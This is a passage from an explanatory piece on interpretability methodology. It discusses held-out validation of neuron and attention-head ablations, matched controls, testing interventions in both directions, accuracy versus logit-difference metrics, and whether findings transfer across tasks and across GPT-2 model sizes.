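**Held-out inputs.** Even if 250,880 measurements were pure noise with a normal distribution, the largest would typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations above the average. The top neuron will therefore seem to have a large effect on the texts used to find it, and we can only tell whether that effect is real by measuring it on new texts. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) split its data this way and found that the rankings of 144 attention heads on the two parts correlated at 0.974. Single components can therefore be measured reliably when their effects are large enough.

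The same study compared its five top heads with 1,000 random draws from the whole model and 1,000 from the same layers. The top heads clearly outperformed both, but the evidence that they were specific to the task was weak. Randomly chosen neurons are a weak control because most have almost no effect. A fairer, matched control would use neurons from the same layer whose writes are about as long, and change their activations by similar amounts.

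If a neuron pushes towards an answer, strengthening its write should make the answer more likely, and weakening or reversing it should make the answer less likely. If large changes in either direction make the answer less likely, the intervention may be disrupting the model. Arora and colleagues tested factors above and below 1 for neuron 8079, but didn't reverse its write.

Accuracy doesn't change unless the top answer does, while an average logit difference can rise because of a few prompts. In the study of addition, ablating some neurons raised the average logit difference but lowered accuracy. The researchers suspect that the ablations greatly helped some prompts and had no effect on others, so it helps to report results for individual prompts as well as the average.

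**Other tasks and models.** When the researchers reworded a question, the groups of twelve neurons ranked nearly the same by effect, but they had little effect on questions about other facts. Results may not carry over to a larger model either. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons that help identify who performs an action. Ablating them lowered performance by 9.4% in GPT-2 Small but only 0.8% in GPT-2 Medium, while ablating random neurons had almost no effect in either model.
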